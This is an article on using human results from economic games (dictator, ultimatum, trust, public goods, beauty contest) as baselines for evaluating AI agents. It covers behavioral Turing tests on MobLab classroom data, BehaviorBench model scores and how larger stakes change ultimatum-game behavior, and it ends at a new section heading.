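# Human Data from Economic Games as Ground Truth for Evaluating AI Agents

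## The games, the human results and three ways to use them

An economic game is an experiment in which the participants' choices decide how much money each takes home. Economists use these games to study fairness, trust, cooperation and bargaining under rules that take a few minutes to explain. Most participants are students, the sums are usually small, and the players normally do not learn each other's names. Since the early 1980s, researchers have run a handful of these games repeatedly in many countries, producing a large and fairly comparable body of evidence on how people treat one another when money is at stake.

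Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to compare machines against that evidence. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, can process a game's instructions and return a choice. So can an AI agent, a system built around a language model that carries out tasks over several steps. Researchers then compare the machine's choice with the human baseline, the recorded choices of people in the same game. Matching the game is difficult because small changes in the rules, payment or participants change human behavior too.

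### Four games and what people do in them

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a second player, who must accept it. A dictator with $10 who passes $3 keeps $7. A purely self-interested dictator, who cares only about their own money, would pass nothing, since the second player cannot respond.

Many people give money anyway. The standard source for the average is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many separate studies) that Christoph Engel published in 2011. *Childhood environmental adversity is not linked to lower levels of cooperative behaviour* reports Engel's finding that students usually give 20 to 30% on average, while people outside universities give closer to half. The participants in the paper's own experiment were not students. They gave an average of 5 of their 10 euros, and many gave exactly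 half. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is as generous as people therefore has to decide first which people to compare it with, because the average gift can differ by a factor of about two between groups.

The moves a game permits also matter. Some versions of the dictator game let the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public register of replications, records a 2014 reanalysis in which Zhang and Ortmann found a significant effect of this option. Engel had found none, and this was the only important difference between their results.

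In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a second player, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. If the responder accepts an offer of $4 out of $10, the proposer gets $6 and the responder gets $4. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, and a self-interested proposer who foresees this would offer the smallest amount the rules allow. Game theorists call this backward induction, because it reasons from the last move to the first.

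Both proposers and responders depart from it. In the first such experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 out of 4 German marks. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum and responders rejected 16.2% of the offers. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most proposers split the sum equally and most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

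Economists usually interpret rejections in the ultimatum game as a willingness to give up money rather than accept unfair treatment. They attribute the offers partly to a preference for fairness and partly to a fear of rejection. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the offer, and students give 20 to 30% instead of about 40%. Fear of rejection therefore probably explains a good part of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game, although the comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

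The pooled data have limits as a benchmark for AI agents. The original papers seldom report how much offers varied within an experiment, so Oosterbeek and colleagues had to use one average per experiment, which they call a crude summary. About 64% of the results come from groups made up mainly of economics or business students, and 28 of the 75 come from the United States. Procedure also affects the results. Under the strategy method, the responder names the lowest acceptable offer before seeing any offer. Proposers offer more under this method, and responders are less willing to accept. A researcher who asks a model for its minimum acceptable offer should compare the reply with those of people who answered the same question, rather than with the decisions of people who responded to an actual offer.

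The trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, adds a gain from cooperation. An investor receives a sum and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies this amount, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much of the larger sum to return. If the investor has $10 and sends $5, the trustee receives $15. If the trustee then returns $6, the investor ends with $11 and the trustee with $9, so both have gained. But a self-interested trustee would return nothing, and an investor who expects that would send nothing. The investor would then keep $10 and the trustee would get nothing, although they could have had $30 between them.

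Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of this experiment with more than 23,000 participants. *Childhood environmental adversity is not linked to lower levels of cooperative behaviour* summarises the finding that investors typically send about half of what they have. Trustees do send money back. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* describes intermediate levels of both trust and reciprocity around the world, even where the players have no prospect of meeting again. With a multiplier of three, the investor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of what they receive, so sending money is partly a bet that a stranger will return at least that much. A person who sends half may expect a good return, may not mind a loss, or may wish the other player well, so the investor's choice is hard to interpret on its own.

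Much of the variation in results between trust experiments comes from how researchers ran them. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 games, Johnson and Mislin traced about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% in trustworthiness to differences in protocol. In the larger collection used in *Trust games*, investors sent less when payment was random or when they played with a simulated counterpart. Trustees returned less when they were students, when they played both roles, or when the multiplier was lower.

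The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member decides how many points to pay into a common fund, and the experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. In the version in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, four players have 20 points each and the multiplier is 1.6, so every point in the fund returns 0.4 points to each player. A player's earnings are:

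earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

If all four players contribute everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 points. If one contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 points, 20 kept and 24 from the fund, and the others end with 24 each. Each point contributed lowers the contributor's total by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined total by 1.2. A self-interested player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do, and a group of such players ends with 20 points each.

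Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, compared this prediction with the opposite one, that altruism or group feeling will lead everyone to contribute everything, and concluded that neither is right. In a typical experiment some people give nothing, some give everything and some give part, and total contributions are between 40 and 60% of the maximum. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups, and *Aging and wisdom* puts the average contribution in that collection at 37.7% of the endowment. In the example above, players contributing that share would each put in about 7.5 of their 20 points and earn about 24.5, compared with 32 under full cooperation. One likely reason this average is below Ledyard's range is that many of the experiments run over several rounds, and Zelmer found that experienced participants contribute less.

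Zelmer also found that people contribute more when each point brings a higher return, when they can communicate, when the group stays together and when the instructions frame the choice positively. They contribute less when members start with unequal sums or when the experimenter first asks what they expect the others to do. Researchers can easily overlook this last effect when they prompt a language model to think about the other players before it chooses. The right baseline for that model would be people who answered a similar question first.

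Ledyard counted at least twelve design choices in even a very plain public goods experiment, including the number and sex of the players and whether they may talk. At least one experimenter had found a significant effect for each choice. Together, these choices allow more than 4,000 different designs. Ledyard compared the game to a physics demonstration that uses a ping-pong ball instead of a steel one. The light ball reveals small forces, but the slightest draft also blows it off course.

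### Why economists pay by results

Most of these averages come from people who played for money. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out every study without real money at stake because the choices in those studies are hypothetical. The practice rests on induced value theory, which *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists among the basic principles of the field. The experimenter ties each outcome of the game to a payment, under rules that the participants know. If people prefer more money to less, the experimenter can then work out what a self-interested player would do and measure how far participants depart from it. Experimental economists avoid deception for the same reason, since a participant who suspects that the announced payments are false no longer faces the incentives that the theory assumes.

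Payment also makes generosity cost money. In a survey, a person can claim to share everything equally at no cost, and may do so to look good or because the question seems to invite it. A dictator who shares $10 equally gives up $5, and a responder who rejects an offer of $2 gives up $2. Researchers can change these costs to see how behavior changes. Zelmer's finding on the return per point, for example, shows that people give more when giving costs less. Even when they are paid, people who know that an experimenter is recording them may behave differently from the way they do in ordinary life. The sums are also usually modest. The median in the ultimatum data of Oosterbeek and colleagues was $10.

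Language models fit awkwardly into this tradition because they have no use for money and lose nothing when they give $10 away. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies that put language models through economic experiments. Four described an imaginary payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. In one study, a model replied that it could not accept tokens as payment. The rule that Oosterbeek and colleagues applied to people would exclude all of these choices as hypothetical. The comparison can still be informative, but it compares a choice that costs a person money with a model's statement of what it would do. An agent that spends a real budget comes somewhat closer to the human case, although the money belongs to somebody else.

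### Being like people, predicting them and dealing with them

Researchers use the human records in three ways, which call for different tests. Many studies treat the recorded choices as a target and test whether an agent behaves as people do. Researchers need this likeness when they use an AI agent as a human surrogate, in place of a human participant. One way to score it is a behavioral Turing test, in which the researcher compares a machine's choice with that of a randomly drawn person and checks which is more common among people. A stricter test, distributional match, requires agreement with the whole spread of human choices.

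The two can give different results, as they did in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They gave four models a series of budget decisions and scored the decisions for consistency from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.994 or higher, significantly above the human participants, yet all four models passed the Turing test. A model that keeps making a choice common among people will do well on such a test even if its choices don't vary as people's do. The models' choices also changed significantly in about half of the games when Wang and colleagues replaced open questions with a list of options.

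An agent can also serve as a forecaster, and then the records work as an answer key. The agent receives a description of the game, perhaps with some facts about the player, and has to state what that person will do. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the usual safeguard: the researcher fits the forecasting rule on one part of the data and measures its errors on another part that played no role in the fitting. A raw score can still mislead. Since people reject only about 16% of ultimatum offers, a forecaster that answered "accept" every time would be right about 84% of the time without any grasp of fairness. Liang discusses a measure called completeness, which Fudenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which corrects for such easy points:

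completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the forecaster) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

The lowest achievable error is rarely zero, because people respond differently to the same offer. In an invented example, the naive guess is wrong on 16% of offers, the best possible forecaster on 8% and the agent on 12%. The agent's completeness is then 0.5, because it achieves half of the improvement over the naive guess that is possible with the same information.

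Records of human play can also help evaluate how well agents sell to, negotiate with or cooperate with people, because they show how people respond. A researcher who knows how often people reject each offer can calculate what an offer earns on average by multiplying the amount the proposer keeps by the chance of acceptance. The researcher also has to say whose outcome counts, since the offer that earns the agent the most may not be the one that earns the most for the person or for the two combined. The calculation assumes that people treat an offer from a machine as they would treat one from a person, which they may not do.

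A single ultimatum offer is enough to separate these abilities. Suppose a person offers an agent $2 out of $10 and the agent accepts. Most people would have rejected the offer, so the agent has not imitated typical human behavior. It has still played well if the measure is its own earnings, because it gained $2 and a typical person would have gained nothing. If a researcher then asks whether a human responder would accept the same $2, the agent may well correctly predict that most would refuse.

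Another agent might follow the textbook argument that $2 is better than nothing and offer a person $2, expecting them to accept. Most people would reject the offer. If fewer than half of responders accept, the agent earns less than $4 on average, while an equal split would have earned it close to $5, because people rarely turn one down. Some people do offer $2, however, so a hundred agents would have to do so as often as people do to match the human spread of offers, even though they would earn less.

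So whether an agent should behave like a person depends on its job. A company that wants an agent to bargain on its behalf gains little from one that occasionally rejects an offer in anger. An economist who wants to test a new rule on simulated people needs those rejections, and needs their frequency to change with the rule as it would among real people. Economists use the term "treatment effect" for a change in behavior caused by changing one feature of an experiment.

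### The first experiments with language models

The practice is only a few years old. In 2022 Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai proposed Turing Experiments, in which a language model simulates a whole sample of participants and the researcher checks whether the simulation reproduces the known result of a classic experiment. The ultimatum game was one of their four test cases. Early in 2023 the economist John Horton gave the idea its best-known name, *homo silicus*, after *homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested person of economic theory. Horton argued that a model trained on human writing can serve as a rough computational stand-in for people, so an economist can assign it money, information and preferences, then observe what it chooses. His tests included simple choices between ways of dividing money and used GPT-3 models, which were far weaker than today's. He saw the method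 chiefly as a cheap way to pilot an experiment before running it with people.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates fifteen studies of strategic games from 2022 to 2026. Teo credits Aher and colleagues with reproducing the general human pattern in the ultimatum game. In most of the bargaining and cooperation studies, models divided money more evenly or cooperated more often than people did. Teo worked largely from abstracts, so the table is better evidence of the direction of the differences than of their size. The clearest numbers come from Brookins and DeBacker's 2023 study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of cases and people in 37%.

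Teo's explanation is that models retrieve the textbook solution of a well-known game, while people, whose ability to calculate is limited, miss it in systematic ways. This agrees with a 2024 study by Kitadai and colleagues, in which models with greater reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game than to the human results. Teo's explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' even splits and frequent cooperation, which are further from the self-interested solution than human choices are.

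The human data in these studies are often weaker than the AI data. Many studies took their human figures from earlier publications instead of giving people and models the same instructions, and two of the fifteen had no human comparison group. Differences in experimental procedure alone shift human averages considerably, so they may explain some of the reported gaps between models and people.

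## Classroom play from MobLab as a test of human likeness

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a model the same instructions that thousands of people have already received. One of the largest collections of such play comes from MobLab, a company whose online platform lets teachers run economic games in class. Every class plays nearly the same version of a game, so the records contain much less of the procedural variation that makes published experiments hard to compare. Researchers first used MobLab's records to test ChatGPT in 2023 and have since tested 20 other models with them.

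### Who the players were

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, compared two versions of ChatGPT with 88,595 people who played on MobLab between 2015 and 2023. The paper circulated in 2023 under the shorter title *A Turing Test*. The players, mostly college and high school students, came from 59 countries, but about 57% of the 15,236 sessions took place in the United States, and the United States, Canada and Poland together account for about three quarters.

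The records cover the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, the prisoner's dilemma and the bomb risk game, which measures how people deal with risk. In that game, one of 100 boxes contains a bomb. A player chooses how many boxes to open and earns one point for each, or nothing if the bomb is among them. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest average earnings, 25 points.

Most of the players earned no money. In *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied MobLab's ultimatum and market games. They looked for the course outlines of the classes involved and found them for 58 of 490 ultimatum sessions. Some teachers offered no reward, some gave credit for taking part, some gave course points based on the result, and a few paid real money. Behavior did not differ significantly between these schemes, but too few classes paid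 money for a useful test of its effect.

Oosterbeek and colleagues would have excluded nearly all of this play because the stakes were hypothetical. But the lack of payment makes the students more comparable to a model than paid participants would be, since neither the students nor the model lose money by being generous.

The averages are still close to those from paid experiments. Offers in introductory economics classes averaged about 40% of the sum, compared with 40.4% in the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues. The average was nearer 35% in the sessions that Lin and colleagues used to compare regions. Dictators gave about $26 out of $100, within the usual range for students. Students in game theory and political economy classes offered over five percentage points less than those in introductory classes, so the baseline depends partly on which teachers chose to use the platform.

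*Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* has two authors who own stakes in MobLab, and Walter Yuan of MobLab co-authored both AI studies discussed below.

### A Turing test without a judge

In Alan Turing's original proposal, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. With suitable prompts, three AI systems convinced the judges that they were the human at least half the time.

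The behavioral Turing test of Mei and colleagues involves no conversation and no judge. They draw one of the agent's answers at random, and the agent wins if that answer is more common among people than a randomly drawn person's choice. In symbols:

score = P( f(a) > f(h) )

Here a is the agent's choice, h is the choice of a randomly drawn person, and f is the share of people who made a given choice. Mei and colleagues made 10,000 draws for each game. They also compared randomly drawn people with one another, because two people often choose differently and one of them must then be less typical.

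By this measure, an agent that always makes the most common human choice can score as far more typically human than a real person. Suppose that 40% of people offer $50 out of $100, 30% offer $40, 20% offer $30 and 10% offer nothing. An agent that always offers $50 wins whenever the randomly drawn person offers anything else, so it scores 0.60. Two random people make the same choice 30% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). Each of them wins half of the remaining comparisons, so people score 0.35 against one another.

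The Wasserstein distance gives a different result. Turning the agent's choices into the human ones would mean moving 30% of them by $10, 20% by $20 and 10% by $50, which averages 3 + 4 + 5 = $12 per choice. An agent that copied the human shares exactly would have a distance of zero but score only 0.35 on the Turing test.

The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that always offers $40 wins only against people who offer $30 or nothing, so it scores 0.30, worse than a random person. But its distance from the human distribution is $10, which is less than the distance for the agent that always offers $50.

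Ties are common, so they need careful treatment. Mei and colleagues report them separately from wins and losses. They count only wins when they say a chatbot beat people in a particular game, but their overall verdict also mentions how often a chatbot won or tied. In the example, counting a tie as half a win would leave the order unchanged, with 0.80 for the agent that always offers $50, 0.50 for a random person and 0.45 for the agent that always offers $40.

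Mei and colleagues also considered a stricter test, in which the judge knows how the agent behaves. If one player offers $50 and the other offers $40, the judge knows the second player is human because the agent never offers $40. The agent that did best on the original test would lose whenever the two offers differed. They rejected this version because Turing's judge had no prior knowledge of the machine, but it is closer to what a researcher needs when an agent that stands in for people has to reproduce the variety of a population.

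### How ChatGPT compared with the students

Mei and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, which they call ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4. Each chatbot played each role in at least 30 separate sessions, without payment. ChatGPT-4 won 45.2% of its comparisons on average, more than the 39.5% that people won against one another. ChatGPT-3 won 30.0%. The order is the same if ties also count as successes: 68.7% for ChatGPT-4, 60.6% for people and 54.7% for ChatGPT-3. The results for ChatGPT-4 differ greatly between games:

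| Game and role | People: wins | ChatGPT-4: wins | ChatGPT-4: ties | ChatGPT-4: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 39.7% | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 39.6% | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Ultimatum, responder | 41.3% | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| Trust, investor | 42.4% | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Trust, trustee | 41.3% | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Public goods | 42.9% | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
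| Bomb risk | 43.7% | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 24.8% | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |

The ultimatum game provides a real case of the invented example. As proposer, ChatGPT-4 offered half in every session. Half is also the most common human offer, so the chatbot could not lose the test of human likeness. But about two thirds of people made other offers, none of which ChatGPT-4 ever made.

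In the trust game, ChatGPT-4 failed the test even though its average investment was close to the human average. Judging from the earnings that Mei and colleagues report, people invested about $44 of their $100 on average and ChatGPT-4 about $46. However, many people invested very little or everything, while ChatGPT-4 usually invested half. The test compares choices only by how common they are, and a choice near the average can be rare.

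ChatGPT-4's worst result was in the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on slightly more people betraying than cooperating. In the first round, 54.9% of people betrayed the other player and 45.1% cooperated, while ChatGPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of its sessions. Because betrayal was the more common human choice, ChatGPT-4 could win only when it betrayed and the person cooperated, which happens in 0.083 × 0.451, or 3.8%, of comparisons. An agent that always betrayed would have won 45.1% and lost none. If 55% of people had cooperated, ChatGPT-4 would have won about 41% with the same behavior, well above the rate for a human player.

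Both chatbots' answers varied more in some games than in others, but they were generally more concentrated than people's. Mei and colleagues argue that this difference tells us little by itself, because the human spread comes from tens of thousands of people who mostly played once, while the chatbot's spread comes from one system answering the same question many times. One person who answered 30 times might also be fairly consistent. This defense is fair if the chatbot stands for one person, but it does not help a researcher who wants to use the chatbot in place of a whole sample. A University of Michigan summary of the study names product design, policymaking and education as areas where this narrowness limits what the chatbot can do.

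### Generosity and its price

Where the chatbots differed from typical students, they were usually more generous and cooperative. ChatGPT-4 gave away half as a dictator, about twice the human average. As a trustee who had received $150 from an investment of $50, it returned about $89, while people returned about $59. Many people gave nothing as a dictator, returned nothing as a trustee or contributed nothing to the public fund, but neither chatbot ever did any of these.

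Mei and colleagues see this as a reason to consider such systems for negotiation, dispute resolution and care. They also calculated what each player would earn, on average, against a partner drawn from the human records. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT-4 would earn $205 and its partner $531, while a person in ChatGPT-4's place would earn $345. ChatGPT-4 and its partner would together earn more than two people would, but a client represented by ChatGPT-4 would earn less than one represented by a person.

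The ultimatum game was the exception. By offering half, ChatGPT-4 would earn about $46 on average, because people accept 92% of such offers. A human proposer would earn less than $34. Nearly a third of random pairings between people end in a rejection, about twice the rate that Oosterbeek and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the responders in this comparison named their minimum in advance, a procedure called the strategy method.

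To summarize these patterns, Mei and colleagues estimated how much weight each player seemed to put on its own earnings. They assumed that a player tries to maximize

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A player with b = 1 is entirely selfish, and one with b = 0.5 cares only about the two players' total payoff. For each value of b, the researchers worked out the best possible choice against the recorded human play and measured how far the actual choices fell short of it. The average squared shortfall was smallest at b = 0.5 for both chatbots and at b = 0.6 for people. The chatbots therefore behaved roughly as if a dollar for the partner were worth as much as a dollar for themselves.

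The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is uncertain, because Mei and colleagues plotted the errors in steps of 0.1 and the human error was only slightly higher at 0.5 than at 0.6. The best weight also depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, purely selfish preferences fit both people and chatbots best. In the dictator game, a weight of 0.5 fits every possible choice equally well, since the total is always $100, so this formula cannot explain why ChatGPT-4 always gives half. Mei and colleagues therefore tried a second formula that favors even splits. It gave an estimated weight on the player's own earnings in the dictator game of 0.66 for people, 0.58 for ChatGPT-3 and 0.50 for ChatGPT-4.

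Small changes in the prompt also changed the chatbots' behavior. ChatGPT-3 gave $35 on average as a dictator, but $46 when Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its choice and $42 when a game host was present. ChatGPT-4 gave $50 in all three cases. But as a responder in the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4 usually accepted as little as $1 when the prompt described it as a mathematician, and usually demanded $50 when described as a legislator. A pass or fail on the Turing test therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

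The two chatbots are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2024, several of the same researchers extended the comparison to five families of chatbots, and they then built a much larger test.

### BehaviorBench

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 12 tasks. The models included general-purpose systems released as late as July 2026 and several that other researchers had trained specifically on human behavior. The best known of these is Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Binz and colleagues trained on data from psychology experiments.

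Four of the tasks use MobLab records:

- The model receives the rules of a game and makes a first move.
- The model also receives the earlier rounds of a particular person and has to give that person's next move.
- The model receives a person's first moves in other games and has to give their first move in a new one.
- The model plays a guessing game, the beauty contest, against recorded human players.

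Six other tasks use a 50-item personality questionnaire, for example to predict one answer from the others. The last two test knowledge of research papers and of economics.

In the first three game tasks, Huang and colleagues converted all choices to a scale from 0 to 100. They measured the distance between the model's choices and the human distribution and, where the model had information about a particular person, the average error in predicting that person's choices. Even a fresh sample from the same people would differ a little from the original, so a distance of zero is not a realistic target. They estimated the realistic minimum by repeatedly drawing samples from the human data.

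| | First move: distance | Next round: error | Next round: distance | New game: error | New game: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated minimum | 2.0 | – | 1.5 | – | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 19.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 22.0 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 27.5 | 18.1 | 6.9 | 27.1 | 16.3 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 23.3 | 11.1 | 29.3 | 13.9 |

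No model came close to the minimum. A small model trained on survey experiments had the best distance for first moves, 16.3. The best error for predicting a person's choice in a new game was 24.8. Across all nine tasks with a distributional score, the best distance was on average 4.6 times the minimum. Newer models were not always better, since GPT 4.1, from 2025, reproduced the spread of next-round choices better than any 2026 model.

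Huang and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat the others, separately for predicting individuals and for matching distributions. Claude Opus 5 came first on individuals and third on distributions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on individuals and first on distributions. The two rankings differed more for other models, such as GPT 5.6 Sol, which was 4th on individuals and 11th on distributions, and Centaur, which was 18th on individuals and 2nd on distributions.

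Part of this conflict is built into the scores. In the invented example of ultimatum offers, a forecaster who knows nothing about a particular person does best by always answering $40, the middle of the distribution. The average error is $10, but the forecasts have no spread. A forecaster who instead draws each answer at random from the human distribution matches it with a distance of zero, but has an average error of $14.40. So a model that varies its answers as people do will look worse at predicting individuals unless it can tell who will give which answer.

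The leading general-purpose models are on the cautious side of this trade-off. Huang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each model's answers, a measure of their spread, by that of the human answers. The ratio was 0.53 for Claude Opus 5, 0.63 for GPT 5.6 Sol and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.93 for Centaur. These ratios are averages over nine tasks, six of which use the personality questionnaire, so they only partly describe economic games.

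The scores for individual games suggest an even narrower range. In the dictator game, 11 of the 20 models are the same distance from the human first moves, 25.8 points. The simplest explanation is that all 11 gave the same answer every time, probably an even split, which would be about 25 points from the human average. If so, several of the strongest models of 2026 play the dictator game as ChatGPT-4 did in 2023. Twelve models likewise share a distance of 17.7 in the bomb risk game, where the obvious repeated answer is 50 boxes.

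In first moves, Centaur was among the best models at matching ultimatum offers and bomb risk choices, with distances of 4.8 and 5.6. But its distance in the dictator game was 26.2, slightly worse than that of the 11 identical models. A model's answers can therefore vary about as much as people's do without matching the human distribution.

### Knowing the distribution and reproducing it

The wording of the first-move task probably explains some of the narrowness. The prompt describes the model as a player and asks what it would choose. It doesn't mention imitating a human population, so always giving half is a reasonable answer.

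In a second version, Huang and colleagues asked each model to state the whole distribution of human choices directly. Most general-purpose models did much better. For first moves, the distance fell from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 24.9 to 6.5 for GPT 5.6 Sol and from 26.7 to 8.9 for Claude Opus 5, but it rose from 16.9 to 32.3 for Centaur.

An economist who needs a forecast of how a class will divide $100 can ask a good general-purpose model for the percentages, but running the same model a hundred times, at least with this prompt, will not produce a hundred separate agents that interact with one another. The economist could ask for the distribution first and then assign each agent a choice drawn from it, but this would give only the agents' first moves, not how each would react later. Good forecasts on these particular games also call for some caution, because Mei and colleagues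 have published the MobLab records online and newer models may have encountered them in training.

Further training can also widen the spread. Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 649,000 examples from the same kinds of sources as the benchmark. No person appeared in both the training and the test data. The models' scores for matching distributions improved by 46 to 63%, while their scores for predicting individuals improved by only 4.0 to 12.3%.

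Huang and colleagues suggest that the distribution is easier to learn because it depends only on the game, while forecasting an individual's choice also requires connecting it to facts about that person. Both scores rose together, which is encouraging in one respect. But the trained models were mostly tested on the same games with new players, so in effect they were trained on how earlier classes played and tested on later ones. Huang and colleagues kept only the prisoner's dilemma entirely out of the training data, so the average gains are little evidence of how the models would do on an unfamiliar game.

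### The beauty contest

The remaining MobLab task, the beauty contest, tests whether a model can win by predicting what people will do. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will find prettiest.

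A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and should choose about 33. If everyone reasons this way, the better choice is 22, and after another step it is about 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the game-theoretic solution. But a player who chooses 0 against ordinary people usually loses, because most people stop after a step or two. To win, a player has to judge how many steps the others will take and reason slightly further.

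Huang and colleagues gave each model the history of a human group, including the average of every earlier round, and asked it for a number that would win the next round. They compared this number with the ones the group had already chosen, so the human players could not react to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 4.1 had the highest win rate, 17%. The rate was 16% for Claude Opus 5, 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8% for GPT 5.4 and 4% for Centaur.

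The best models' 17% win rate means little without the number of players, which Huang and colleagues do not report, though they present the figure as a sign of how difficult the benchmark is. The game's prompt leaves a blank for the number, so it may also have varied between groups. If ties are rare, an average player wins about 25% of the time in a group of four, 17% in a group of six, and 3% in a class of 30. The best models would therefore be worse than average in the group of four, average in the group of six, and exceptionally good judges of other people in the class of 30.

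The differences between models are easier to interpret, since all of them faced the same kind of recorded groups. Centaur's low rate shows that a model with a humanlike spread of answers need not be good at beating people. Some GPT models may have low rates for a different reason. When Huang and colleagues asked for a first guess without any history, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.6 Terra were both exactly 35.5 points from the human distribution. A model that always answered 0 would be that far away if people guessed 35.5 on average, which is plausible for students. If that is what happened, both models gave the textbook solution, which people rarely choose.

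## The ultimatum game when the stakes rise

The MobLab students mostly played for points, so they lost little by rejecting an unfair offer. With real money, rejecting a 20% offer costs $2 when the sum is $10 and more than two months' pay when the sum is a year's income. If people stop rejecting low offers when the sum is large, small-stakes games will be a misleading benchmark for agents in large transactions.

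### Bargaining over a year's income

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of raising the stakes in eight villages in northeast India, where low wages made very large stakes affordable. The 916 participants formed 458 pairs, and each pair played once, for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. The smallest sum was worth about $0.41 and the largest about $410, roughly a year's income.

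People rarely make very low offers, so an ordinary experiment would have given responders few chances to reject one. Andersen and colleagues therefore added advice to the instructions, explaining that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount, and that the proposer would then earn the most by making the smallest possible offer. As a result, 88% of offers were below 30% of the sum.

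The average offers in the table come from *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), which reanalysed the data. The rejection rates come from *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016), a survey of similar experiments, and cover only the participants who had not earned money in an earlier task.

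| Stake in rupees | Hours of local wages | Pairs | Average offer | Rejections (no earlier earnings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 201 | 24.2% | 46.4% |
| 200 | 16 | 124 | 17.4% | 36.0% |
| 2,000 | 160 | 109 | 14.4% | 19.6% |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | 24 | 12.1% | 0% |

As the stakes rose, offers shrank as a share of the sum but grew from about 5 rupees to about 2,400. Responders rejected offers less often at high stakes, even though they were less equal.

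The last row is based on only 24 pairs. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary on an economics blog, one of the 24 responders rejected the offer, so one more rejection would have doubled the rate. At 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, responders in the two groups combined still rejected more than a quarter of the offers. The summary also raises ethical concerns about nudging poor villagers towards offers that could cost them a month's or a year's income.

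Other experiments support the fall in rejections better than the fall in offers. In Slovakia, Slonim and Roth raised the stakes from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages, and rejections fell from 17.1% to 8.8%. Offers fell only as players gained experience over ten rounds. In the pooled data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, offers and rejections both fall as the stakes rise. But Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1995) found neither effect in Indonesia, where the stakes reached three times participants' monthly spending. Proposers became slightly less selfish, and responders were as likely as before to reject an offer of a given percentage. Karagözoğlu and Urhan, who describe the 1999 version of that study, report that acceptance rose with the stakes.

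Language models can play only for imaginary money, so people's answers about imaginary sums are a closer comparison. Straub and Murnighan asked people for the lowest offer they would accept. The average was 20% for sums of $10 to $100, 16.6% for an imaginary $1,000 and 10.5% for an imaginary $1,000,000. So people take the size of the sum into account even when the money is imaginary.

### Ten models with the villagers' instructions

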